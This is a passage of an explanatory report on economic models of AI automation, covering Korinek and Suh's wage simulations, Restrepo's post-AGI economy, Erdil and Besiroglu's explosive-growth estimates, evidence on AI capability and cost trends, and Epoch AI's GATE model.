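When machines perform half the tasks, nine units of capital cover that half and one unit of labor covers the other. Each automated task gets nine times as much input as each human one, so human work is the bottleneck and a unit of labor earns far more than a unit of capital. As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automating one more task raises demand for the remaining human work but also crowds workers into fewer tasks. In this example, the gain in demand outweighs the crowding until machines perform 68 percent of tasks. After that, wages fall although output still rises.

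At 90 percent, every task gets the same amount of input whether a person or a machine performs it, and labor is no longer scarce. Beyond that point, the human-only tasks no longer occupy all the workers, so firms employ some of them alongside machines on tasks that either can do. Labor and capital are then interchangeable at the margin, and a worker earns what an equivalent machine earns. Output becomes Y = A × (K + L), which no longer depends on the automated share, so automating the last 10 percent of tasks does not by itself raise output, and further growth comes only from more capital.

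The crossover, when human work stops being scarce, comes when the automated share of tasks equals K/(K + L), regardless of σ. Weak links don't delay it, but they make human work very valuable beforehand and the later fall in wages steeper. In another of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital and σ at 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent before the automated share reaches 91 percent.

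### The race between automation and investment

Investment can postpone the crossover, the point at which labor stops being scarce. With nine units of capital per unit of labor, it comes when 90 percent of tasks are automated, and with 99 units, when 99 percent are. Near the end of automation, keeping labor scarce requires the capital stock to roughly double each time the share of tasks left to people halves, and wages depend on whether capital grows at least that fast.

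The growth of capital depends in turn on how much people save. As automation nears completion, the economy's growth rate in the model approaches

(A − ρ − δ) / η

where A is the output from one unit of capital in a year, δ is the fraction of capital that wears out, ρ measures how impatient households are, and η measures how reluctant they are to postpone consumption. Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5, δ at 0.1, ρ at 0.04 and η at 2, which gives 18 percent a year.

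With these values and σ at 0.5, an economy with an unbounded range of tasks can take three paths. If firms automate up to 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year, capital keeps up easily and wages grow at twice the rate of automation. Between 9 and 18 percent a year, capital is the constraint, and faster automation slows wage growth. At 15 percent, for example, wages grow 6 percent a year. Above 18 percent, labor is no longer scarce and wages fall to the return on capital.

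Throughout the middle range, labor's share of income approaches zero because output grows faster than wages. Korinek and Suh write in their March 2024 text that the share approaches one, but this contradicts their own formulas. The 9 percent limit corresponds to the ceiling of about 8 percent in the illustrative economy based on Aghion and colleagues' model, but wages can keep rising somewhat beyond it.

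Korinek and Suh originally wrote that wages would rise permanently if the tail of complex tasks was "sufficiently thick." In their abstract on the National Bureau of Economic Research website, the condition is instead that automation proceeds slowly enough. The two conditions are linked because the pace of automation depends on both how many complex tasks there are and how fast the frontier moves. If the frontier doubles every two years, wages keep rising as long as each tenfold increase in compute automates less than about 70 percent of the remaining tasks. If it doubles every six months, the limit is about 26 percent.

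When the range of tasks is bounded, no saving rate protects wages, because capital would have to grow infinitely fast to keep labor scarce as the human share of tasks approaches zero. Korinek and Suh calculate an upper limit for wages by assuming that the capital stock adjusts instantly to each advance in automation. That limit keeps rising until the last task is automated, then drops immediately to A.

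### Four simulations

Korinek and Suh ran four simulations with the values above. Each starts with machines performing 61 percent of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor. They chose these starting values to reproduce a labor share of 66 percent, so the 61 percent is not a measurement of how much work machines do now.

| Scenario | How the human share of tasks shrinks | Output | Wages |
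|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | By 1 percent of itself each year | Grows about 2 percent a year | Rise indefinitely, slightly slower than output |
| Full automation in 20 years | By about 2 percentage points a year, to zero | Growth settles at 18 percent a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Full automation in 5 years | By about 8 percentage points a year, to zero | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
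| Burst, then a long tail | Very fast at first, then slowly | Grows quickly, then in line with slower automation | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The parameters imply a wage of about 1.40 at the start. After the collapse the wage equals A, or 0.5, a little over a third of its starting level. It stays there because nothing in these simulations raises A. Output meanwhile doubles about every four years. Korinek and Suh model a single household that supplies all the labor and owns all the capital, so its total income rises rapidly despite the fall in its wage. The outcome would be very different for a person with no capital, but the simulations do not show this because they do not divide ownership among people.

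Growth rises to 18 percent because full automation ends diminishing returns to capital. In the starting economy, an extra unit of capital adds only about 0.16 units of output a year, because there are too few workers to complement it. After full automation it adds 0.5, however much capital there already is. Households respond by saving 56 percent of output in the long run, compared with the roughly 22 percent needed to replace worn-out capital at the start. The growth rate is sensitive to A, the yearly output of each unit of capital after full automation. If A were 0.3 instead of 0.5, growth would be 8 percent.

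In the 5-year case, wages collapse well before machines can do everything. Without new investment, labor would stop being scarce after 2.7 years, when machines perform 82 percent of tasks. Investment delays that only slightly. In the 20-year case, capital has much more time to accumulate, and wages hold up for longer.

In the burst scenario, wages collapse but later recover. AI takes over a large block of tasks within a few years, perhaps most cognitive work, but a long tail remains that machines cannot do or that society withholds from them. Labor becomes abundant relative to capital because there is still too little capital for all the newly automated tasks. Capital then accumulates until, around year 9, the remaining human tasks are the bottleneck again. If people kept 5 percent of tasks, for example, that would require 19 units of capital per unit of labor, about four times the starting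 stock. Wages would be very low for about six years, which is a long time for people who depend on them.

All four simulations leave out delays in adoption. Firms automate a task as soon as it becomes technically possible, and any machine can move to any automated task. Korinek and Suh relax the second assumption in an extension where each task needs its own type of capital. After a sudden jump in what AI can do, no compute is in place at first to run the newly automatable tasks, so people keep doing them. Compute then earns as much as the workers it replaces, and all investment goes into it. Wages fall until machines have fully taken over these tasks, then rise again as more compute accumulates. The unusually high returns to compute eventually disappear.

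### Fixed resources and jobs reserved for people

The business-as-usual result depends on capital growing without limit. Korinek and Suh drop that condition by adding a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals or energy, that receives 10 percent of income. Each new machine has less of the resource to use, so the return on capital falls until households stop adding to the capital stock. Automation continues, and eventually the stock, which is no longer growing, becomes too small to keep labor scarce. With automation as slow as in the business-as-usual case, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25. Output stagnates, and the wage ends at 0.14, well below the 0.5 in the full-automation cases, even though the range of human tasks is unlimited.

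This extension assumes that the economy never learns to use the resource more efficiently. Korinek and Suh consider faster technical progress in a separate extension, where machines also perform research. Once machines do enough of both research and production, A grows ever faster, and wages rise with it because they are at least as high as A. A fixed resource lowers wages and automated research raises them, but Korinek and Suh do not model both together. They also distinguish resources that nobody can make from temporary shortages. Chips and chip factories may be bottlenecks for a while, but firms can build more of them.

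A society could also keep wages up by reserving some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If people kept 10 percent of tasks forever and A did not change, the model's formulas imply that wages would eventually settle at about ten times their starting level, and output at about twelve times. Under full automation, output would instead keep doubling every four years.

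Growth can continue if the share of tasks reserved for people shrinks slowly. Korinek and Suh calculate that wages grow fastest in the long run when firms automate 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year, nine times the business-as-usual pace. In the 20-year scenario, a government seeking the highest wage growth would leave automation unrestricted until year 14 and restrain it after that. Wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but it eventually reaches almost all of what the economy could have produced.

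Reserving jobs for humans protects wages in this model because every task is a weak link. A human judge earns a high wage when output depends on judging and nothing can substitute for it. If people could settle disputes through an AI mediator instead, reserving the judge's job would protect wages much less. Korinek and Suh also expect some restrictions to erode. Human judges may become hard to defend if machines are demonstrably fairer, and robots may become hard to keep out of personal services if customers cannot tell them from people.

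Workers are all alike in the baseline model, but in another extension they differ in the most complex task they can perform. Once machines can do every task a worker can, that worker earns only what a machine earns, while workers who can do more complex tasks share the scarce work that remains. If only a few people can do the most complex tasks, their pay may rise without limit while almost everyone else's collapses. The average wage would then be a poor measure of what most workers earn.

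### Evidence on the speed of progress

The 5-year and 20-year dates are inputs to the model. Korinek and Suh took them from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away, or between 2028 and 2043. The range was one expert's judgment, and Hinton had only recently changed his mind about whether machines would become more intelligent than people. The estimate has still had some influence, since Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* uses Korinek and Suh's paper as one of its benchmarks for an extreme scenario.

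Researchers have since begun to measure progress in a way that fits the idea of a moving frontier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced its "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028, a few months after the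 early end of Hinton's range.

The rate of improvement is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR may also have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time. Long tasks are also scarce in the data. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon of about 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra still concluded from such results that forecasts made in January had been much too cautious.

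These measurements support Korinek and Suh's premise that the frontier moves exponentially, but they do not show how much human work lies just beyond it. METR ranks tasks by how long they take people, while Korinek and Suh rank them by how much compute they require, and no one has measured how the economy's tasks are distributed on either scale. An AI system that can do a programming task that takes a person a week may be able to do most of the economy's tasks or only a small fraction of them.

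Software results are even weaker evidence about the far end of the range, which determines long-run wages. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the burst scenario at first resembles the 5-year scenario, with fast automation and a wage collapse in both. The two later diverge because AI remains unable to perform some tasks in the burst scenario. In either scenario, one would expect fast progress on tasks that AI can already learn.

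AI may also be improving unusually fast at software because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people often read a measure of software engineering as a sign that AI will soon replace knowledge workers in general.

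METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, AI models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score work too. Still, in an economic model where every task is a weak link, a few such tasks would keep human work valuable for as long as machines could not do them.

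Tidy test tasks may also overstate what AI can do in a workplace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside two AI companies, requiring an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed on its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison combines different models and kinds of task and relies on several conversions. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would delay Korinek and Suh's scenarios by about a year and a half. The delay would be longer if performance on real work improves more slowly, as Naam found it did at OpenAI between June and October 2026.

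## When computing power can do the work of people

Once automation is complete in Korinek and Suh's model, machines and workers are interchangeable, so an economy that can build machines can in effect build workers. This premise is the clearest difference between the newer models and the older ones. In the older models, the size of the workforce depends on population and investment cannot add to it, whereas in the newer ones firms can buy digital workers. A digital worker is the amount of running AI needed to do one person's work on a given task.

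### Growth when investment can buy workers

If an economy invests 30 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, and starts with 0.5 units of output per unit of capital, its capital grows 10 percent in the first year. Investment adds 15 percent (0.30 × 0.5) and wear removes 5 percent.

Growth cannot continue at that pace with a fixed workforce, because each added machine leaves fewer workers per machine and lowers output per unit of capital. Growth stops when that ratio falls to one sixth. Saving 30 percent of output then provides new capital equal to 5 percent of the existing stock, just enough to replace what wears out. If capital has a weight of one third in the multiplied version of the production formula, output ends up 1.7 times as high as it began. More saving would raise that level, but growth would still stop without better technology.

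Now suppose output can also buy digital workers. Firms divide their spending so that the last dollar earns the same in machines as in digital workers, which keeps the two in fixed proportion as both grow. Doubling both doubles output, so returns no longer diminish. Once digital workers far outnumber people,

Y = B × W

growth = s × B − δ

where W is the combined stock of machines and digital workers valued at cost, B is the output from each unit of it, s is the saving rate and δ is depreciation. This is Aghion and colleagues' full-automation case, with digital workers as part of the capital. The same numbers now give 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 10 percent a year, for as long as saving continues.

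| Year | Output with a fixed workforce | Output with digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 117 |

The 10 percent growth rate is sensitive to the price of digital workers and to how fast the stock wears out. If digital workers cost half as much, B rises to about 0.79 and growth rises to 19 percent. If the stock wears out at 15 percent a year instead of 5, which is plausible for an economy full of computer chips, growth falls to zero.

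### Restrepo's economy after AGI

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what people would earn in an economy where computing power can do their work. Restrepo, who developed the model of new tasks with Acemoglu, has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

In the model, people or computers can do each type of work, and the amount that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute needed to match one person. As long as AI cannot do the work at all, α is infinite. AGI means that α has become finite for every type of work, though it may still be very large. The other premise is that the total supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

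Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. Possible examples are producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, without becoming ever more expensive. The chapter's examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support, judging and perhaps academic economics. In Korinek and Suh's model, every task is a bottleneck.

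All bottleneck work is eventually automated in this economy, even where people have a comparative advantage. If AI did half of the bottleneck work and people did the other half, the AI half would grow with compute while the human half stood still. At some point the economy would gain more by moving compute into the human half. People may go on doing bottleneck work alongside AI, but output no longer depends on them. When all work is of this kind, the production formula becomes

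Y = A × (Q + H)

where A is the output from one unit of compute, Q is now total compute, and H is the compute it would take to replace every worker at the most compute-intensive work they can do. People and computers used to multiply each other's contribution, and now their contributions simply add up. A worker is worth the compute that he or she saves, so the wage is A times that amount.

Suppose a unit of compute produces $10,000 of output a year and replacing a worker takes five units. Each worker then earns $50,000. The table shows an economy of 100 such workers as it adds compute.

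| Units of compute | Yearly output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | $55 million | $50,000 | 9% |
| 50,000 | $505 million | $50,000 | 1% |

In the long run, output grows at the same rate as compute, wages stop growing, and labor's share of income approaches zero. The cost of compute also limits wages in supplementary work. If a hotel receptionist's job takes five units of compute, costing $50,000 in total, hotels keep human receptionists only while they cost less than that. Restrepo points out that such a job stays with people because so many workers are already available for it that their pay is low.

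The chapter also considers AI that does research, in which case output grows faster than compute. But growth does not accelerate without limit, because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. By contrast, the economy with 10 percent growth described above uses its output to buy digital workers, so anything that makes them more productive also lets it buy more of them.

The labor share could take a while to fall even if AGI arrived tomorrow. Restrepo puts the world's computers at 10²¹ operations per second, citing a count from 2023, and a human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, eight billion brains have between 8,000 and 8 million times the computing power of all the machines. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate the machines would catch up in the early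 to middle 2030s. But this compares only raw operations, and an AI system might need far more or far fewer of them than a brain to do the same job.

### Whether wages fall

Restrepo also proves that total wages are at least as high after AGI as before it. If a representative 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AI and went back to the old methods, they would produce what they used to and earn their old wages. If that were more than they could earn outside, the move would raise total output. But competitive markets already arrange production efficiently, so no such move can raise output, and wages outside the zone cannot be lower than the old ones.

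Restrepo's result is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations because the two compare wages with different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute, in which labor is the only scarce input. Korinek and Suh start partway through automation, where today's workers also are, when machines have already raised wages well above their level without compute. Full automation then takes that gain away.

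A zone without AI would need today's machines and methods to keep today's living standards. It would have to pay the going return on those machines, which roughly triples in Korinek and Suh's simulations. Restrepo's proof therefore offers little reassurance to people who already work with a lot of capital. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails if production needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them, but expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy too. The proof is also about total wages, and the wages of particular groups can fall even if compute and skill are the only scarce inputs.

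How workers would experience the fall depends on whether chips or algorithms are in short supply. If firms know how to automate a job but lack the chips, automation spreads gradually. Total wages rise throughout, although workers in the occupations being automated lose ground for a time. If chips are plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough takes effect at once and wages jump up or down. Workers whose last remaining task is automated always take a sudden pay cut, because until then essential work couldn't be done without their skill. Chips seem scarce at present. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure and bill usage, appears to be growing much faster than supply. But this is little evidence about work AI can't yet do at any price, where algorithms still limit automation.

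### How cheap a digital worker has to be

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculated what digital workers would have to cost for growth to become explosive, which they define as world output exceeding its previous peak by 30 percent within a year. They used the same kind of growth model as above, with no technical progress, a weight of 0.7 on labor, and US figures of 165 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. Growth passes 30 percent if

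c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of adding one digital worker to the workforce. The limit is about $15,000 when the economy saves 20 percent of output, $27,000 at 30 percent and $40,000 at 40 percent.

Their own estimate of the cost is also about $15,000. Their best guess is that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and they priced the hardware needed to match it, assuming AI software as efficient as a brain. If the brain performs 10¹⁶, which is within the range they cite, the cost is $150,000 and no feasible saving rate is enough.

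The $15,000 also looks like the cost of one year's work, but the formula requires the cost of a worker who stays in the workforce. Erdil and Besiroglu assume a chip that costs $30,000, uses another $30,000 of electricity over three years and does the computing of 1.6 brains. At the resulting cost of $37,500 per digital worker, the economy would have to save 38 percent of output. They also leave out depreciation because they consider it small, but a chip with a three-year life loses about a third of its value each year. By their own estimate, depreciation of 30 percent doubles the saving required. But they also cite evidence that the cost of computation halves every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years. Their case is therefore much stronger for AGI arriving in the 2030s than it would have been for AGI arriving in 2023.

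Their equations also imply a wage for people. At 30 percent growth and 20 percent saving, each dollar invested has to produce $1.50 of output a year, so a $15,000 digital worker earns $22,500 a year, and so does a person doing the same work. That is far below average US pay, and a tenfold fall in the price of digital workers would cut it in half. In Restrepo's model, halving the compute needed for every task leaves wages unchanged, because a person's work is then worth half as much compute but each unit of compute produces twice as much. Under their equations, wages fall because the machines that people work with don't get cheaper along with the digital workers.

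Erdil and Besiroglu make two further arguments for explosive growth. The first is that digital researchers would speed up invention, so output would rise more than in proportion to inputs. The second is that automation could cause a one-time jump in output. If AI made 90 percent of tasks nearly free and all other resources moved to the remaining 10 percent, output would rise a hundredfold with σ at 0.5, or 58 percent a year over ten years. If a quarter of tasks remained and σ were one third, output would rise only eightfold, or 23 percent a year over ten years, which is below their threshold. They consider this second argument weaker than the others, partly because nobody knows what share of tasks would remain.

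### The objections to explosive growth

Regulation could keep digital workers out of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is more plausible than it was a decade earlier, because training advanced AI takes data centers too large to hide. But they expect AI controls to work more like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, than like the regulation of nuclear power. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery, but smugglers defeated both bans. As algorithms improve, advanced AI would need smaller and smaller computers, so enforcement would need ever more surveillance.

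Automation might also be slow. A ten-thousandfold rise in output, spread evenly over 80 years, is growth of only 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that automation could take so long, because forecasts do not put the compute needed for full automation that far above the compute needed for AI to have noticeable effects. They also argue that growth would be uneven. When tasks are complements, automating the last few removes the remaining bottlenecks, so most of the growth comes at the end. This reply assumes that full automation will happen.

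If people couldn't trust AI systems to do what their users want, they would have to check the work and make the important decisions themselves, so the effect would be similar to that of missing capabilities. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that this makes it less far-fetched that a quarter of tasks would stay with people, in which case the one-time jump falls short.

They estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that built-up land could expand nearly a hundredfold. At 30 percent a year, output would grow a hundredfold in under 18 years, so natural resource limits of that size would eventually stop explosive growth but wouldn't keep it from starting. The time needed to build power plants and factories is a harder problem. Their best precedent is China, whose economy grew about 10 percent a year over long periods and 15 percent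 at its peak. Reaching 30 percent would mean doubling that peak, which is a bigger step than they suggest because China was adopting machines and methods that already existed elsewhere.

Erdil and Besiroglu think each of these objections is unlikely to block explosive growth by itself. Several of the objections depend on how strongly tasks complement each other, so if one of them is right, others probably are too. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even, but they warn against confidence in that number because the models are being applied far beyond the data economists built them to fit.

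### What AI work costs now

Researchers can now measure prices instead of inferring them from the brain. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

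The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr, who has written with Restrepo, asked how much of the decline comes from investors covering AI companies' losses. Subsidies would lower the price of AI below the cost of the resources it uses, which is the cost that matters in a growth model.

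Other measurements show much smaller declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compiled the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that, adjusted for quality, they roughly halved each year. But the price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because the extra tokens used by reasoning models outweighed the lower price per token. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data also changes the quality-adjusted figure by more than half. Earlier estimates varied even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one yearly decline of about threefold on a mathematics test and others of up to a thousandfold.

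The measures differ in what they hold constant. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches an old score, while many buyers use newer models that compute for longer before answering. The growth models depend on the price of doing a whole person's work, which no one can yet quote. In Restrepo's notation, α is falling fast for some tasks and is still infinite for others. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organization tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff, and none met its standard for an employee.

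Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated from shipments of memory chips that hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run enough top-tier agents, working day and night, to match the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If a fifth of this hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing that revenue by a fifth of the hours gives about $19,000 to $190,000 for one employee's yearly hours, depending on how the ends of the two ranges are paired. So an hour of the best AI may not be much cheaper than an hour of human work, though an agent can get more done in that time. Li and Bye compare only hours and note that the quality of the work varies.

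### Physical work and human service

The price of computation doesn't include the machines needed for physical work. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines a job requires, and treats compute and energy as a single bundle when the work is physical. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of $15,000 per digital worker excludes robots, but they mention that an industrial system for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000. If every digital worker needed one, the cost would be $115,000 and their formula would give a required saving rate of 83 percent of output. Mass production would make robots cheaper, and many digital workers would never need one. Still, explosive growth in their model requires cheap robots as well as cheap computation, unless the physical share of work is small.

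Some customers may also want a person to do the work. Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, and imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and combines the skills of the world's best therapists. This argument is persuasive where people care about the result, but it fails where they are paying for a human to do the work, as they might at a concert or a funeral. If households always spent 10 percent of their income on such services, labor's share of income could not fall below about 10 percent, and wages would rise with the economy's total income.

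## GATE: a growth model that includes the building of AI

The models described so far take the pace at which AI learns new tasks as given. Korinek and Suh assume that the frontier of automation rises at a fixed rate, and Restrepo does not model what drives the growth of compute. In reality, companies pay for this progress, and they spend more when they expect AI to earn more. A model of that spending can include the feedback loop in which AI raises output and part of the extra output pays for better AI.

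The research group Epoch AI built such a model, called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate economics, where it combines the economy and the climate in one system. Erdil and Besiroglu also wrote the 2023 paper on explosive growth, and GATE turns much of that paper's reasoning into a simulation that anyone can run online.

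### Davidson's compute-centric model

GATE's main forerunner is Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, which the funder Open Philanthropy published in 2023. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, as it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He measured the gap in effective compute, which is the number of operations a computer performs multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms halve the operations needed for a given result, each operation counts double. His best guess was that the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train, but he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.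 The evidence for these estimates was thin. GPT-3 had used about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough. A comparison of human brain sizes with IQ scores suggested a factor of only about 100.

If effective compute in the largest training run grew by half an order of magnitude a year, a four-order increase would take eight years. A fuller simulation gave 12 years without help from AI, and five when AI sped up both research and production. When Davidson varied the uncertain inputs, the median was about three years, with a 10 percent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance of more than 12.5.

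These results depend on how investment responds, which Davidson set by assumption. In Davidson's model, investors "wake up" once AI can automate 6 percent of tasks, and human effort then grows 17 percent a year in hardware research and 25 percent a year in software research. In GATE, investment instead depends on how profitable it is. GATE also covers physical tasks, which Davidson left out.

### From spending to effective compute

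In GATE, money for AI can go to chips, hardware research or software research. Together they determine effective compute:

C = Q × S

where Q is the number of operations that the world's AI chips can perform in a year and S is software efficiency, set to 1 for early 2025. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only new chips.

At the start, a dollar buys chips that perform about 10¹⁸ operations a year, based on the price of Nvidia's H100. Each year, 30 percent of the stock wears out. Chips cost more when they are bought faster, because new chip factories take around two years to build. Under the default cost formula, an extra chip costs (1 + 2x)³ times its list price, where x is the year's additions as a share of the existing stock. The last chip costs about four times the list price when purchases only replace worn-out chips (x = 0.3), eight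 times at x = 0.5, and 27 times at x = 1.

Research raises software efficiency according to

growth rate of S = θ × R^λ / S^φ

where R is yearly research spending and θ fits the formula to recent progress, about 70 percent a year. This is a semi-endogenous growth equation: ideas get harder to find as S rises, so research spending has to keep rising too. With λ at 0.14 and φ at 0.32, ten times as much spending lifts growth from 70 percent to 97 percent, while a tenfold improvement in software cuts the growth rate by half. A further term slows progress as software nears a ceiling. Hardware follows the same equation, starting at 27.5 percent a year. The paper is inconsistent about some of these values. Its table lists λ for software as 0.0625, for example, although the text calculates θ from 0.14.

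### From effective compute to digital workers

Effective compute can train AI or run it. In GATE, all training adds to a single training run, whose size determines which tasks AI can perform. The run starts at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the estimated amount used to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Letting a trained model work longer on a problem can replace some training. By default, using up to 100,000 times as much compute to run the model can substitute for making the training run about 300 times larger.

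As in Korinek and Suh's model, tasks are ranked by the compute they require. Epoch AI's documentation does not specify which real tasks come first. Machines perform 10 percent of tasks at the start, and the share stays there until training reaches a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase in training adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can perform every task at 10³⁶·⁵ (roughly 3 × 10³⁶) operations. With longer running time, the training run has to grow about 230-fold before AI automates anything new, about 5,000-fold to reach 30 percent of tasks, about 100,000-fold to reach half and about 200 million-fold to reach all of them.

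The figure for full automation comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who compared AI training with the computation in brains and in evolution. It is about three trillion times the computation a human brain performs in its first 30 years. Users can set it anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹.

The number of digital workers on task i is

Nᵢ = Cᵢ / Dᵢ

where Cᵢ is the compute that runs AI on the task and Dᵢ is the compute that one digital worker needs. Dᵢ rises from 10¹⁵ operations a year for the easiest task, an estimate based on software that reads printed characters, to 10²⁴ for the hardest, which is about 30 times Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues' figure for a human brain. At the list prices and software of early 2025, the chips for a digital worker cost a tenth of a cent for the easiest task and $1 million for the hardest.

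Dᵢ is higher still if the training run is too small for the task. By default it rises with the square of the shortfall, so a run one tenth of the required size multiplies Dᵢ by 100. More training therefore both widens the range of tasks AI can perform and lowers Dᵢ for digital workers on tasks that AI can only just perform.

### One dollar around the loop

Human and digital workers combine into effective labor, E, which then combines with ordinary capital, K:

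E = [ average over tasks of (Lᵢ + Nᵢ)^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y = A × E^0.65 × K^0.35

Lᵢ is the number of people working on task i, and Nᵢ is zero wherever AI cannot do the task. The elasticity of substitution across tasks, σ, is 0.61 by default, so low output on any one task holds down total output. Users can add a fixed resource such as land, but its default weight is zero. Output then goes to consumption, ordinary capital, chips and both kinds of research.

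Suppose AI has become able to do a task halfway up the ranking, with a training run one tenth of the required size, while software and chip prices are still those of early 2025. A digital worker on this task needs about 3 × 10²¹ operations a year. If the year's additions to the chip stock equal half the stock, an extra dollar buys 12.5 cents' worth of chips at list prices, and a digital worker costs about $25,000.

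The average worker in GATE adds about $20,000 of output a year, which is 65 percent of the world's $110 trillion of output divided among 3.6 billion workers. If digital workers are as scarce on this task as people are on the others, each adds the same amount. The dollar then raises output by 79 cents in the first year, and by less in later years as the chips wear out. If a fifth of output is spent on AI, 16 cents of the first year's gain is reinvested.

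A tenfold larger training run would cut the cost of this digital worker from $25,000 to $250. But the gain from adding more digital workers falls quickly. Once they outnumber the people on each remaining human task by ten to one, another digital worker on the task adds only about 2 percent as much as another person would. Spending on training that lets AI do new tasks then brings a better return than running more AI on old ones.

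### What the default settings produce

A single planner makes all these decisions, choosing the spending plan that gives a representative household the highest welfare over time. The planner knows in advance how much compute each further task will take. These are some of the main settings:

| Setting | Default | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute for full automation | 10³⁶·⁵ | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ |
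| Tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Elasticity of substitution across tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| Best possible software, relative to 2025 | 10,000 times | 50 to 100 million times |
| Best possible chips per dollar, relative to 2025 | 100,000 times | 1,000 to 10 million times |
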